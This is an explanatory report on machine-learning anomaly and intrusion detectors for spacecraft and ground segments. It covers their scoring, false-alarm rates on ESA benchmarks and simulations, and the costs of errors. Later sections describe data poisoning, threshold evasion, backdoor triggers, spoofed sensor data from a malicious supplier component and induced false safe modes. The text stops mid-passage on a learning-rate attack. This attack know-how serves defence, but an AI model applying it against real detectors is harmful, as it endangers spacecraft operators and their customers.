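# Data poisoning and false alarms in machine-learning detectors for spacecraft and ground systems

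## What do learned detectors watch, and how do they decide to raise an alarm?

An anomaly detector is a program that flags data departing from a learned or fixed picture of normal behaviour, whatever the cause. Spacecraft operators have long relied on simple ones, mostly alarm limits on quantities such as temperature and voltage. Space agencies and companies are now building machine-learning versions, which learn what is normal from past data so that engineers don't have to specify it. They are doing this partly for security. Many intrusion detectors, which search traffic, commands, logs or telemetry for signs of an attack, depend on examples of known attacks, but hardly any recordings of real attacks on spacecraft exist. A model of normal behaviour can be built without such examples.

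An attacker who can influence the data from which a detector learns normal behavior, or who knows the rule that sets the alarm level, may be able to hide an intrusion or trigger false alarms. Few experiments on this use data from real spacecraft. Most rely on simulation or on industrial plants on the ground, so how much weight a result deserves depends a good deal on where it came from.

### A space system and its traditional alarms

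The space segment of a mission is the satellite or group of satellites. The ground segment is the antennas, control centres, networks and servers on Earth that operate a spacecraft. Radio or optical links carry telecommands (instructions from the ground) up to the spacecraft and telemetry (the spacecraft's measurements of its own state, such as temperatures, voltages and wheel speeds) down. *AI-based Security Monitoring for Space* (Roberts, Franke and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works for European Space Agency (ESA) missions. Ground stations pass telemetry to a mission control system, which also sends out the telecommands. A planning system and a flight dynamics system work out which commands the spacecraft should execute and when, and hand over the schedule as files. The spacecraft is out of contact most of the time. During these periods it executes commands stored on board and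 records its telemetry, which it sends down at the next pass over a station. A detector on the ground therefore gets much of its data late.

A traditional alarm goes off when a reading leaves a fixed range, such as the minimum and maximum temperatures engineers set for a battery. Automatic fault handling on board builds on the same idea. *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2026) describes conventional systems as combining preset thresholds with confirmation times and human supervision. A confirmation time is how long a reading must stay out of range before the software reacts, so that one corrupted value does not set off a chain of switching.

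If the on-board software cannot clear a serious fault, it can put the spacecraft into safe mode, a protective state in which the spacecraft stops its mission work and keeps only essential functions running. Engineers on the ground then look for the cause. Because safe mode interrupts the mission, an enemy can benefit from triggering it. *Towards Embedded Intrusion Detection in Satellites* (Lolive, Auriol and Nicomette) includes an attack scenario in which a single telecommand forces a satellite into a fail-safe configuration at a bad moment.

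Fixed limits work well for failures that engineers have foreseen, but Capelli and colleagues point out that such limits miss slow degradation and unknown faults. Limits on single channels also miss abnormal combinations. For example, a motor's current and temperature can each be within limits even when the two values make no physical sense together.

### Intrusions, faults and where they meet

Intrusion detectors and fault detectors come from different fields and use different data. For example, the on-board intrusion detector that Lolive and colleagues were developing in 2025 has three probes. The first measures the size, rate and spacing of telecommand packets as they arrive, but cannot read their content because the link is encrypted. The second reads each command and its parameters after decryption. The third monitors the software bus, the channel over which the satellite's own programs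 exchange messages, because a supplier could have delivered a payload containing malicious software that never needs to send anything over the radio link.

Detectors have more data to monitor on the ground. Roberts and colleagues include logs, which can record failed logins and unexpected file transfers, and planning files. Planning files are attractive because a manipulated schedule exists well before the spacecraft carries it out, so a detector could in principle catch it in time.

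Fault detectors, by contrast, mostly read telemetry and flag readings that look wrong, whether or not an attacker caused them. An attack with physical effects on a spacecraft will tend to disturb those readings. Lolive and colleagues describe a series of telecommands, each harmless by itself, that together push a satellite off its trajectory. Inspecting the commands one by one would find nothing, but the attitude and orbit data would slowly deviate from normal. In *Beyond Obscurity*, a 2026 proposal for small satellites, Davis, Slay and Arachchilage design for this overlap, expecting both faults and cyberattacks to appear as falling agreement with a learned normal state. An operator therefore cannot tell from the agreement score alone which of the two has happened.

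Roberts and colleagues caution against relying too heavily on this. Faults occur at random, but intruders often try to cover their tracks, and by the time a routinely monitored parameter changes, it may be too late to respond. Their approach combines commands, schedules, logs and telemetry on one timeline, so that an unscheduled command, or one without its usual effect, stands out. They also recommend adding space weather and radio interference data to help distinguish attacks from natural events, though their first prototype did not include them.

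### How a window of telemetry becomes an alarm

Capelli and colleagues, for example, built a detector that monitors four reaction wheels, the motor-driven flywheels that turn a satellite by speeding up or slowing down. The data are real telemetry from an ESA Earth-observation mission, with four channels per wheel (16 in all) covering measurements such as motor performance, rotation and temperature.

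The detector first cuts the telemetry into windows of 16 consecutive samples, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. An autoencoder, a neural network in two halves, is then trained on about 850,000 windows of normal behaviour. The encoder turns a window into an internal code, and the decoder tries to rebuild the window from that code. Training adjusts some two million parameters until the rebuilt window is close to the original. The network rebuilds strange windows badly, probably because it was trained only on normal ones. A lack of room in the code cannot be the whole reason, since the code holds 256 numbers, exactly as many as the window.

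When a new window $X$ arrives, the network produces its reconstruction $\hat X$. The difference between what a model predicted or reconstructed and what the sensors measured is the residual. Squaring the residual at every point and adding up gives the anomaly score:

$$S(X)=\lVert X-\hat X\rVert_F^2=\sum_{i=1}^{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}\left(x_{ij}-\hat x_{ij}\right)^2$$

The detector raises an alarm if $S(X)$ exceeds a threshold. Capelli and colleagues chose a threshold that keeps the false positive rate, the share of normal cases that raise an alarm, below 0.001. Choosing the threshold this way requires no examples of attacks or faults, but both the model and the threshold rest on the assumption that the data treated as normal are in fact normal.

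To test the detector, the team corrupted real windows with noise, constant offsets, spikes, steps and a distortion of the signal's spectrum. The scores separated corrupted from normal windows almost perfectly, but each corruption was about as strong as the signal itself. The team considers that a demanding test, though an intruder trying to stay hidden would presumably make much fainter changes.

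Other detectors use a model to predict the next stretch of telemetry from the most recent one, then compare the prediction with what arrives. The rest of the procedure is the same, although the threshold need not be fixed. One NASA telemetry detector recalculates it from recent errors.

Adding up squared residuals has a weakness, because it ignores how the channels normally move together. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. Let $e$ be the vector of residuals at one moment, $\mu$ its average in normal data and $K$ its covariance matrix, which records how much each residual varies and how strongly each pair varies together. Then

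$$D(e)=\sqrt{(e-\mu)^{\top}K^{-1}(e-\mu)}$$

For example, the residuals for a wheel's motor current and temperature might each average zero in normal data, with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. When the model's value for the current is too low, its value for the temperature is then usually too low as well. Residuals of (2, 2) and (2, −2) both have a sum of squares of 8, so a threshold of 9 lets both pass. The squared Mahalanobis distance is (4 − 7.2 + 4)/0.19, or about 4.2, for the first pair and (4 + 7.2 + 4)/0.19 = 80 for the second. With the same threshold, only the second pair raises an alarm, because residuals this large nearly always have the same sign in normal data.

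Capelli and colleagues also use the squared distance, but for a different purpose. After an alarm, a second stage sorts the network's internal activity into clusters, using a formula that includes this distance. It then uses the clusters to suggest to engineers what sort of anomaly has occurred and on which wheel.

Text needs a different kind of score. For ESA's ground logs, Roberts and colleagues convert each log message into a vector so that messages with similar meanings lie close together. A new message's anomaly score is its distance to the nearest message in a reference collection of normal ones. This method does not use a network to reconstruct data, but it still measures how far new data is from normal data and compares the result with a threshold.

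### Projects on the ground and in orbit

None of these detectors has gone beyond testing, judging by their builders' own accounts.

ESA's Artificial Intelligence Security Monitoring Platform runs on the ground and is trained on data from a real ESA mission. Because the team could not assume that the mission's records contained any, it staged attacks in a test environment that joined the mission's actual control software to a spacecraft simulator. The nearest-message method detected some of them, including repeated password guessing against the control system, jamming of the telemetry signal and the execution of commands from a manipulated planning file. Roberts and colleagues say this depends on choosing a suitable threshold. An earlier method based on clustering produced too many false alarms to be usable. These first results cover only the control system's logs. In May 2025 the team was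 still validating the platform and had yet to connect it to live mission data.

The reaction-wheel detector is research on recorded telemetry, but the University of Bologna, Thales Alenia Space and ESA designed it with on-board use in mind. The main reason for on-board detection is speed. A satellite may be in touch with the ground only once every couple of hours, according to a report by AFCEA, a US association for military communications, and a warning that arrives four hours after an attack is of little use. Customers are also pressing for on-board detection. Davis and colleagues cite a 2025 instruction from the US Committee on National Security Systems that makes real-time intrusion detection and prevention on board part of the minimum defence for satellites supporting national security missions.

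For CubeSats, small satellites assembled from 10-centimetre units, the work is at an earlier stage. Davis and colleagues have proposed a detector that learns a normal profile from tests before launch and refines it during the first orbits, but they report no experiments with it. In 2025, Lolive and colleagues were developing their detector on NOS3, a NASA simulator for small satellites. They prefer methods without machine learning where possible, because satellite training data are lacking and operators need to understand an alarm. They do describe one learned system, CANSat-IDS, which keeps the modules that check message timing on the satellite and moves the heavier ones that examine content to the ground. Urbano, Girard and colleagues describe the wider French project to which Lolive's detector belongs in *A Satellite Constellation Simulator for Space Systems Cybersecurity Research and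 Development*. That project, which also runs in simulation, adds commercial probes on the ground that apply statistics and machine learning to the traffic on the space link.

Of these detectors, only Silent Shield, from the consulting firm Deloitte, has flown. Via Satellite's *Deloitte Launches Cyber Defense Payload for Satellites* (2025) reports that it was announced on 30 July 2025 and describes it as a separate payload that operators can add as hardware or as software alone. It receives data through a one-way diode, which lets information in but not out, so it can observe the rest of the satellite without interfering with it. The prototype flies on Deloitte-1, a 22-pound CubeSat that the company attacks on purpose. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Satellite Will Help Cyber Defenders Train to Stop Hackers in Orbit* reports that Deloitte had prepared 20 attacks and carried out six, all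 of which Silent Shield had detected. In one of them, malicious software was able to pose as another part of the payload because components on the satellite's internal network do not check who sent a message.

This is a real result from orbit, but it is small and comes from the company that sells the product. Deloitte's staff also gave their attackers access to the satellite, which a real intruder would first have to gain. It is also unclear whether a learned model contributed much to the result. An undated article by the space company Kratos reports that Deloitte was sending Silent Shield's data to computers on the ground to train models, and that limits on size, weight and power had so far kept it from running them in orbit as planned. In April 2026 Deloitte (2026) announced that two more of the nine satellites it intends to launch had reached orbit. The company was still "maturing" Silent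 Shield, according to the head of its US space practice, and was building a software-only version for satellites already in service.

### Why operators retrain their models

A detector's model of normal behavior goes out of date. Bearings wear, batteries lose capacity, the pattern of sunlight and shadow changes with the season, and a new mission phase can involve turning on an instrument that had been off for years. This gradual, benign change is called drift. A model that is never updated will treat more and more of it as anomalous, until there are too many alarms to read.

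Some of the mismatch exists from the first day. Tests before launch cannot reproduce every condition in orbit, so Davis and colleagues want to refine their profile after launch. On the ground, Roberts and colleagues found slight differences between the logs of different software versions, and sharp rises in the anomaly score at the start of each ground-station pass, which is a routine event. They suggest that an analyst investigate the alarm and, if the message is normal, add it to the reference collection. This can continue while the detector is in service. The platform's dashboard also lets analysts mark alarms as true or false, and later retraining uses these labels.

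After such a correction, any message that closely resembles the new entry also scores low, because the score is the distance to the nearest normal example. The analyst wants this if the verdict was right, but if it was wrong, the detector will miss similar messages until somebody removes the entry.

Retraining on recent telemetry can also conflict with one purpose of learned detectors, which is to find slow degradation that fixed limits miss. A worn bearing and a harmless seasonal change can both appear as a gradual trend in the data, and a model retrained often enough will stop flagging either.

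### Poisoning, evasion and backdoors

Data poisoning means changing the data a model learns from so that the trained model errs as the attacker wishes. With an autoencoder, the attacker might add windows containing a certain disturbance to the training set, so that the network learns to reconstruct it and the residual shrinks. Poisoned data can also raise the alarm threshold. Suppose an operator sets the threshold so that one in a thousand of 200,000 supposedly normal windows, or 200, score above it. If the attacker supplied 400 of those windows and they score higher than all the rest, half of them will fall below the threshold. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposal similarly works only if the hardware and software behind the first profile are trustworthy.

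Evasion means changing the input to an already trained model so that it gives the wrong result. An intruder who knows roughly where the threshold lies could spread a manoeuvre over many small commands to keep every window's residual below the threshold, or word a log entry to resemble a routine one. This requires some knowledge of the detector or a chance to test inputs and watch for a reaction.

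A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, a reaction-wheel detector with a backdoor could report faults correctly but stay silent whenever a fault coincided with a small, specific ripple in one temperature channel. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by tampering with the model itself, for instance at a supplier. Ordinary acceptance tests are unlikely to reveal it because the testers don't know which ripple to include.

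An attacker can use any of these methods to hide an intrusion or to cause false alarms. Hiding an intrusion lowers the detector's recall, the share of real attacks or faults that raise an alarm. False alarms lower its precision, the share of alarms that correspond to a real attack or fault, and wear down the people who have to investigate them. They can also help hide an intrusion, because an analyst who has dismissed fifty false alarms may well dismiss the next alarm even if it is real, and mark it as normal for the next round of retraining.

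The harm a false alarm does depends on the response to it. Today, an alarm is mostly a message to an operator. But Deloitte has spoken of later versions of Silent Shield that would respond automatically by switching off a payload, turning the satellite or putting it into safe mode. The Kratos article warns that false alarms which trigger such responses could do more damage than the attacks. Encryption may well prevent an outsider from sending the telecommand for safe mode, but if the response is automatic, the outsider might be able to trigger safe mode by making the detector raise an alarm.

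## How often are they wrong without an attacker, and what does an error cost?

Detectors make mistakes even without an attacker, and an attack matters only if it makes them less accurate. An intruder may not need to poison a detector that already misses half of all events, and a few extra false alarms change little if it already raises one every few minutes.

The results below come from real ESA telemetry, a testbed that combines real sensors with simulation, and a fully simulated constellation. Scores are higher when more of the data is simulated, but the tasks also differ.

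### Real telemetry from ESA missions

The most thorough test on real spacecraft data is the European Space Agency Anomaly Detection Benchmark (ESA-ADB). *European Space Agency Dataset and Benchmark for Real-World Anomaly Detection* describes how Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues built it with ESA's operations engineers. They collected years of telemetry from three missions, covering 224 channels and the execution times of 821 telecommands. The engineers picked missions whose past anomalies had been hard to catch with fixed limits.

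Of the 1,430 events the team labelled, only 157 are anomalies, meaning unplanned and unwanted changes such as a hardware failure or an unexpected response to a command. Another 716 are rare nominal events, which are unusual but expected, such as manoeuvres, resets and eclipses. The rest are communication gaps and corrupted data. The team left one mission out of the tests because it had many gaps and only a few anomalies, which were trivially easy to detect. For the other two, the team trained the detectors on the first half of the data (84 months for one mission and 21 for the other) and tested them on the second half.

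An alarm counts as correct if it overlaps with a labelled event at any point, since an approximate location is enough for an engineer to start investigating. This rule has a loophole. A detector that never stops alarming overlaps with every event and so has perfect precision. The team therefore multiplies precision by a correction:

$$P=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\left(1-\frac{t_{FP}}{t_N}\right)$$

Here $TP$ is the number of events detected, $FP$ is the number of false alarms, $t_{FP}$ is the total duration of the false alarms, and $t_N$ is the total duration of normal data. A detector that raises a permanent alarm now scores zero.

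The table gives corrected precision, then recall, for some of the detectors. Telemanom is the NASA detector whose threshold adapts to recent errors, and pruning discards Telemanom's less pronounced alarms. An isolation forest splits the data at random and flags points that are easy to separate from the rest. The detector in the last row works much like a traditional alarm, flagging any value more than five standard deviations from a channel's mean.

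| Detector | Mission 1, 6 channels | Mission 1, all channels | Mission 2, 11 channels | Mission 2, all channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemanom, pruned | 0.999 / 0.424 | 0.050 / 0.870 | 0.978 / 0.540 | 0.058 / 0.964 |
| Telemanom, not pruned | 0.148 / 0.894 | 0.007 / 0.946 | 0.188 / 0.986 | 0.052 / 0.992 |
| Isolation forest on windows | <0.001 / 0.738 | ran out of memory | 0.951 / 0.940 | 0.034 / 0.746 |
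| Five standard deviations | 0.288 / 0.169 | 0.002 / 0.761 | 0.061 / 1.000 | 0.052 / 0.992 |

On six channels of Mission 1, Telemanom with pruning hardly ever raised a false alarm, but it missed 58% of the events. Without pruning, it found 89% of them, but most of its alarms were false. On the full set of channels, the best precision of any detector was 0.05 for Mission 1 and 0.064 for Mission 2. Those figures mean as many as 19 false alarms for every event detected on Mission 1 and 15 on Mission 2.

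Part of the reason is that every additional channel can raise its own false alarms. If each of 1,000 independent channels had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a given hour, there would be a 63% chance of at least one that hour. Real channels are connected, and Kotowski and colleagues found that a false detection in one channel often spreads to unrelated ones. Noise and changes in the sampling rate caused many more false alarms. The last 18 months of Mission 1 also contain severe drift in several groups of channels.

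The team mostly used each algorithm's default settings, so careful tuning would probably improve these numbers. Even so, it concluded that widely used detectors are not yet suitable for effective deployment.

None of the detectors can tell an anomaly from a rare nominal event, so the table counts both as correct detections, which overstates how well the detectors find anomalies. An operator might accept one alarm for a new type of manoeuvre, but not an alarm every time the spacecraft repeats it. Mission 2 has 613 rare nominal events and only 31 anomalies. Nine of the anomalies are in the test half, and no detector accurately detected all nine. The isolation forest's excellent score on 11 channels mainly shows that it can find planned operations that cause large, sudden changes.

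Telling an anomaly from a nominal event often depends on knowing which commands were sent. In several classes of event in Mission 1, the same change in the same channel is nominal if a telecommand caused it and an anomaly otherwise. The team would like future detectors to learn this distinction. That would reduce false alarms, but a detector might then also miss changes caused by an intruder's command, unless another system checks whether the command was scheduled.

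### Newer models on the same data

In July 2026, Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues tested five more models on ESA-ADB (*Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection*, 2026). Three are neural networks trained on labelled examples of past anomalies, and two are statistical methods that need no labels.

A graph attention network, which learns how much each channel should influence related channels, had the best result on a full set of channels. On Mission 1 its precision was 0.83 and its recall was 0.63, far better than anything in the original benchmark. It did much worse on Mission 2, where its precision was 0.15 and the best of the five models had a precision of 0.24 and a recall of 0.69. On the six-channel version of Mission 1, the graph attention network found about 1% of the events.

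Even these numbers may be unreliable. Nguyen and colleagues leave out the correction for long false alarms, so their precision is not directly comparable with the original. One model has the same five scores, to four decimal places, on two missions, which looks like a copying error. Some combined scores do not match the precision and recall printed next to them; for example, one is 0.22 where the formula gives 0.48. The accuracy figures for the neural networks are much too high for the event-based formula in the paper, so the team may have scored those models sample by sample. The large improvement on Mission 1 should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

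Training a model on labelled faults also creates a security problem, because the model learns what those faults looked like and an attack may not resemble any of them.

### Attacks in a testbed and in simulation

The UNSW-IoTSAT dataset covers normal operation and six labelled types of attack: jamming, spoofing, replay of old messages, denial of service, interception with tampering, and eavesdropping. It comes from a testbed with two satellite nodes and a ground station, which used real sensor measurements and radio communication but simulated orbits.

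Stein, Francia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal and Multimodal Deep Learning for Cyberattack Detection in LEO Satellite Systems*, trained several models on this dataset to identify the attack under way. Their best model, a transformer that takes eight consecutive observations as input, was right 91.7% of the time. Its macro F1 was 85.6%. F1 combines precision and recall for one class, and macro F1 averages it over all classes, so rare attacks count as much as common ones. The model did worse on some attacks, identifying 63.5% of replay observations and misclassifying about half of the denial-of-service observations as eavesdropping.

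The transformer's performance depended heavily on which measurements it received. Its macro F1 was 82.4% with only radio measurements, such as signal strength and error rates, but 9.4% with only hardware measurements, such as voltage, current and magnetic field. The hardware measurements most resemble ESA-ADB's telemetry, and at least in this testbed they contained almost no usable sign of these attacks. This supports the caution from ESA's security-monitoring team that an intrusion may show up in routine parameters only late or not at all.

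The eavesdropping results are odd because someone who only listens to a radio signal normally leaves no trace in the satellite's measurements. Eavesdropping makes up a quarter of the test data, so the model must have recognised most of it to reach its overall accuracy. The model may have learned something about how the testbed produced or labelled that class.

The highest scores come from CLIF, a detector for attacks on the laser links between satellites. Kohli, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026), in *CLIF*, simulated 24 hours of traffic in the first shells of Starlink (1,584 satellites) and Amazon's Kuiper (1,156 satellites), and in a network joining the two. A shell is a group of satellites at roughly the same altitude and inclination. Each satellite runs its own detector with 12 inputs per link. Three compare the neighbouring satellite's distance, speed and direction with the values expected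 from its known orbit, which helps to expose an impostor. The other nine are traffic measurements, such as delay, packet loss and queue length. The anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance from normal data, and the team set each satellite's threshold so that 0.5% of clean validation data would exceed it.

The team then injected ten types of attack, including ones in which satellites impersonate others, drop packets or flood a link. On the simulated Starlink shell, the detector's recall was about 99.5% and its false positive rate was 0.6%. On the joint network, recall fell to 94.8%, and the detector caught only 76.3% of Sybil attacks, in which a compromised satellite claims several false identities, because the number of neighbours already varies a lot on links between the two constellations.

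Kohli and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data from real links and assumed that an attacker cannot tamper with the orbit data and does not adapt to the detector. Even within one simulated day, normal behaviour shifted enough to push the false positive rate above its 0.5% target. It would presumably shift more in a real constellation as the satellites age, the constellation grows and its software changes.

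### What a low false positive rate means when attacks are rare

A false positive rate of 0.5% produces many false alarms in a constellation because there are so many links to check. Each of the 1,584 satellites in the Starlink shell has four laser terminals, and each link uses two, so there are about 3,168 links. Checking all of them once gives about 16 false alarms. The simulation takes a reading every minute, so there would be almost 23,000 false alarms a day.

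How many of the alarms are real depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that in one check out of 10,000 the link really is under attack. This figure is an assumption, chosen for illustration and not based on any measurement. With a recall of 99.5%, precision is

$$\frac{0.995\times 0.0001}{0.995\times 0.0001+0.005\times 0.9999}\approx 0.02$$

About one alarm in 50 is real. Improving recall to 100% would leave precision at 2%, because nearly all the alarms come from normal links. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall by a factor of 50, to about 0.01%.

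Kohli and colleagues report a precision of 99.4% for almost the same recall and false positive rate, because half of their test cases are attacks. Half of the test data in Stein and colleagues' study are also attacks. Precision measured on such data is a very poor guide to what an operator would see.

An attack rate of one in 10,000 checks is probably too high. In this shell, it would mean one link was under attack for more than seven and a half hours every day. *Rethinking Satellite Cybersecurity* (Peled, Aizikovich and colleagues, 2023), in a list since updated to 2026, counts a little over 200 publicly reported satellite incidents since 1962, more than 80 of them since 2019. The list doesn't give a rate per check, because it covers everything from jamming to break-ins at ground stations, and many attacks surely never become public. But if one link in the shell came under attack for seven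 and a half hours once a year, only about one alarm in 18,000 would be real.

An operator can reduce false alerts by having the detector alert someone only after three alarms in a row on the same link. If false alarms were independent from one minute to the next, the whole shell would then produce roughly one false alert every two days. But congestion can keep a link's score high for many minutes, so false alarms are unlikely to be independent and the real improvement would be smaller. An attacker who knows the rule could also avoid an alert by attacking for only two minutes at a time.

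### Why published scores can mislead

Many papers on spacecraft telemetry report much better results than ESA-ADB. Many of these papers use two datasets that NASA researchers released in 2018, one from the Soil Moisture Active Passive satellite (SMAP) and one from the Mars Science Laboratory mission (MSL). More than 200 publications mention these datasets. Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh, whose criticism Kotowski and colleagues summarise, argue that such datasets create an illusion of progress. Many of the anomalies are so obvious that trivial methods find them, some labels are wrong, and anomalies take up an unrealistic share of the data. The recordings also tend to end in a failure, which favours a detector that simply becomes more likely to raise an alarm towards the end.

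A detector also can't learn from these datasets how channels normally move together, because the 82 channels are separate recordings that are not synchronised with each other.

A popular scoring method makes this worse. Under "point adjustment", a detector that flags a single sample in an anomaly gets credit for every sample in it. SMAP and MSL together have 105 anomalies, which cover 9% of the samples and last about 600 samples on average. If every anomaly had the average length, a detector that ignored the data and flagged one sample in a hundred at random would hit 99.8% of them at least once. After point adjustment, its recall would be 99.8% and its precision about 91%.

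A model's measured performance also depends on how researchers divide the data into training and test sets. Consecutive observations from one attack are nearly identical, so a model can recognise an attack in the test set because it trained on the observation just before. When Stein and colleagues kept each attack entirely in one set, two of their models had macro F1 scores of 84.7% and 82.1%. When they distributed the observations at random, both scores rose to about 92%.

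ESA-ADB avoids many of these flaws, but it can't show how well a detector finds attacks. Stein and colleagues point out that the labels in ESA-ADB and a similar dataset from ESA's OPS-SAT satellite mostly mark operational anomalies. ESA-ADB does not label telecommands, because judging whether a command is wrong would require the mission plan and expert knowledge. A malicious command therefore affects the scores only if it also produces a labelled event in the telemetry.

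A detector's recall on faults in real telemetry or on simulated attacks may not predict its recall on real attacks. The false alarm results from ESA-ADB are more useful for security, because an intrusion detector reading the same telemetry as a fault detector must handle the same noise, gaps and manoeuvres.

### What errors cost when a person responds

In mission control today, an alarm usually starts a manual investigation. Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2025), in *The Making of the European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection*, report that every operations engineer they worked with named false positives as the most important problem with existing detectors. They take time to resolve and make engineers less willing to trust or adopt the system. The engineers also said that even a correct alarm does more harm than good if it continues after the start of a long anomaly.

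If an analyst needed 15 minutes per alarm (again an assumption), the simulated Starlink shell's 16 alarms a minute would require about 240 analysts on duty at all times. In practice, the operator would raise the threshold or ignore most of the alarms, and either response would lower the share of attacks that anyone notices.

The engineers' preference is built into the benchmark's main score, which weights precision twice as heavily as recall:

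$$F_{0.5}=\frac{1.25\,P\,R}{0.25\,P+R}$$

On six channels of Mission 1, this gives pruned Telemanom a score of 0.79 and the unpruned version 0.18, although the unpruned version finds twice as many events. If recall counted twice as much as precision, the scores would be 0.48 and 0.45. Which version is better therefore depends heavily on how serious a missed event is.

Missing a fault sometimes does little harm. The machine-learning team found several real anomalies that were missing from the engineers' reports, and these were usually subtle and of little practical importance. But Nguyen and colleagues note that failing to catch a critical anomaly in time can mean losing part or all of a spacecraft.

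A missed attack can do a different kind of harm, because the intruder can continue and may pick the most damaging moment. In the 2022 attack on Viasat's KA-SAT network, according to Stein and colleagues, the attackers compromised ground systems used to manage customers' terminals and disabled tens of thousands of modems across Europe. It isn't clear that a better detector would have stopped this. Still, a security team has good reason to accept more false alarms than an engineer looking for faults would, if it has the people to investigate them.

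### What errors cost when the response is automatic

With an automatic response, the cost of a false alarm is the cost of whatever the spacecraft does next. Let $q$ be the probability that an alarm is real, $H$ the harm that the response prevents if it is, and $C$ the cost of responding for no reason. Responding automatically is worthwhile only if

$$qH>(1-q)C$$

At a precision of 2%, the harm prevented must be about 50 times the cost of an unnecessary response.

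Some responses can easily meet that standard, such as recording extra data for the next ground contact, which has almost no downside. Shutting down a suspicious link is more disruptive. If every alarm in the simulated shell closed a link for ten minutes, about 150 links, or nearly 5% of the total, would be closed unnecessarily at any given time. Customers might notice slower service, although the network could route around many of the gaps.

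A false alarm is most disruptive when it triggers safe mode, because restoring normal operations can take several ground contacts. If each false alarm in the shell sent one satellite into safe mode, there would be 1,584 unnecessary safe modes in 100 minutes, an average of one per satellite. CLIF only reports its alarms to an operator on the ground, and no sensible operator would let every alarm trigger safe mode. But a false positive rate that is acceptable when alarms only warn an operator can be disastrous when they trigger commands automatically.

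A satellite can be out of contact for hours, so an automatic response may prevent harm that a person would be too late to stop. That increases $H$ but not $q$. An operator who wants automatic safe mode therefore needs either a much stricter threshold than for a message to an analyst or a second, independent sign of an attack.

This calculation also assumes that false alarms are accidents. An attacker who can cause them on demand, for instance with a planted trigger that causes repeated safe modes, can choose when the satellite stops working.

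## Where could an attacker reach the training data, and has it happened?

Telemetry passes through several stages before a detector learns from it. A sensor takes a reading, on-board software packs it into a message, and a radio link carries it to the ground. The ground segment stores it, sometimes for years, until engineers select the stretches they consider normal and train a model on them. If the detector runs in orbit, the operator must also upload the trained model. An attacker at any of these stages could change what the detector learns, but some stages are much easier to reach than others.

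### Sensors, suppliers and the radio link

The earliest place to falsify telemetry is the spacecraft itself. Small satellites contain many parts from outside suppliers, who typically deliver compiled software without its source code. The satellite's builder can check such a part's output, but not how it works inside. *Space Threat Landscape* (2025), a report by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists supply chains and off-the-shelf parts among the space sector's key risks.

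In *Silent Subversion*, Vanlyssel, Roman and Anwar (2026) wrote a malicious component and tested it in NOS3, NASA's simulator for small satellites. The component was disguised as an ordinary supplier's module and behaved normally throughout integration testing. After the simulated satellite had been running for a set time, the component switched off the star tracker, the camera that works out a satellite's orientation from the stars. It then sent false readings once a second in the correct format. The ground software accepted them as genuine, and the status data still showed a working star tracker.

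The ground archive stored the invented readings as star tracker data, with nothing to show where they came from. The ground logs held no trace of the command that had switched off the real star tracker, because that command never left the satellite. A detector trained on this archive would treat the invented readings as normal behaviour.

This last step is an inference, because Vanlyssel and colleagues did not train a detector. They tested one sensor, only in simulation, and assumed an attacker who had access to a component before launch and knew the satellite's internal messages in detail. They did not estimate how often anyone has such access.

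The effect would also depend on when the component became active. A detector trained only on tests before launch would learn from unaltered data, because the component would still be dormant. The small-satellite detector that Davis and colleagues propose refines its profile during the first orbits, so it could learn from false readings if the component became active early enough. A detector that also uses gyroscope data might flag a disagreement between the gyroscopes and the star tracker, unless they had disagreed throughout its training.

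An attacker could use the radio link without having a part on board the satellite. Vanlyssel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, Firefly, in which researchers overpowered a satellite's downlink with their own signal and inserted fake wildfires into Earth-observation data. A similar attack might put false telemetry into an archive if the receiving system does not verify who sent the data. The attacker would have to transmit from within range of the ground station while the satellite was overhead, and would probably need many passes before the false data made up a noticeable share of several years of telemetry.

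An outsider can more easily influence a detector that learns from the radio traffic itself. One of Lolive and colleagues' probes measures the size and timing of arriving packets. If a model learned what is normal from those measurements, anyone transmitting towards the satellite during the learning period could add to its training data, perhaps even if the satellite rejected every message. Jamming can also remove data, leaving the model with few examples of what the satellite was doing at the time.

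### Archives, labels, training and upload

On the ground, the main suspect is an insider, according to *Space-Domain AI Applications need Rigorous Security Risk Analysis*, a preliminary assessment by Weber and Franke from March 2024. They matched risks to the people most likely to cause them. They list hackers, states, criminals, terrorists and competitors for false sensor data that mislead a telemetry model already in use, but only compromised insiders for poisoned training data from a mission's own records. An outsider could in principle break in and alter the records, but they expect it to be easier to recruit someone who already has access. This is expert judgement, not based on a count of incidents.

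One mission in ESA's benchmark has seven years of training data, which nobody will check by hand, so an attacker could easily alter a few hours of it unnoticed. But those few hours would have little influence on a model trained on so much data. They would matter most in situations for which the model has few other examples, such as a manoeuvre that the spacecraft performs twice a year. Deleting the genuine examples of that manoeuvre could have a similar effect.

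An attacker can poison a detector through its labels without touching the telemetry. For an autoencoder, labelling mostly means deciding which windows count as normal. If someone removes an incident from the anomaly reports, the telemetry from that incident may end up in the training set as normal data. Oversights, such as the anomalies missing from the engineers' reports in ESA's benchmark, have the same effect. Roberts and colleagues built ESA's security-monitoring platform, which uses analysts' verdicts on past alarms in later retraining, so a dishonest analyst could teach the detector to ignore a particular kind of event.

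The server that trains the model is another target. Weber and Franke call tampering with the learning program "algorithm poisoning" and expect it from hackers, states and competitors as well as insiders. Thummala, Sharma and colleagues (2024) demonstrated a version of this in *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft*, using a simulation built on NASA flight software. They assumed the attacker had already broken into the ground segment and could load an altered model onto the spacecraft. Their model predicted changes in velocity for navigation and was not a detector. The team trained it on real sensor data from a suborbital flight of Blue Origin's New Shepard rocket.

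The attack left these data alone. It changed one setting, the learning rate $\eta$, in the rule that adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ during training:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta_t,x_t,y_t)$$

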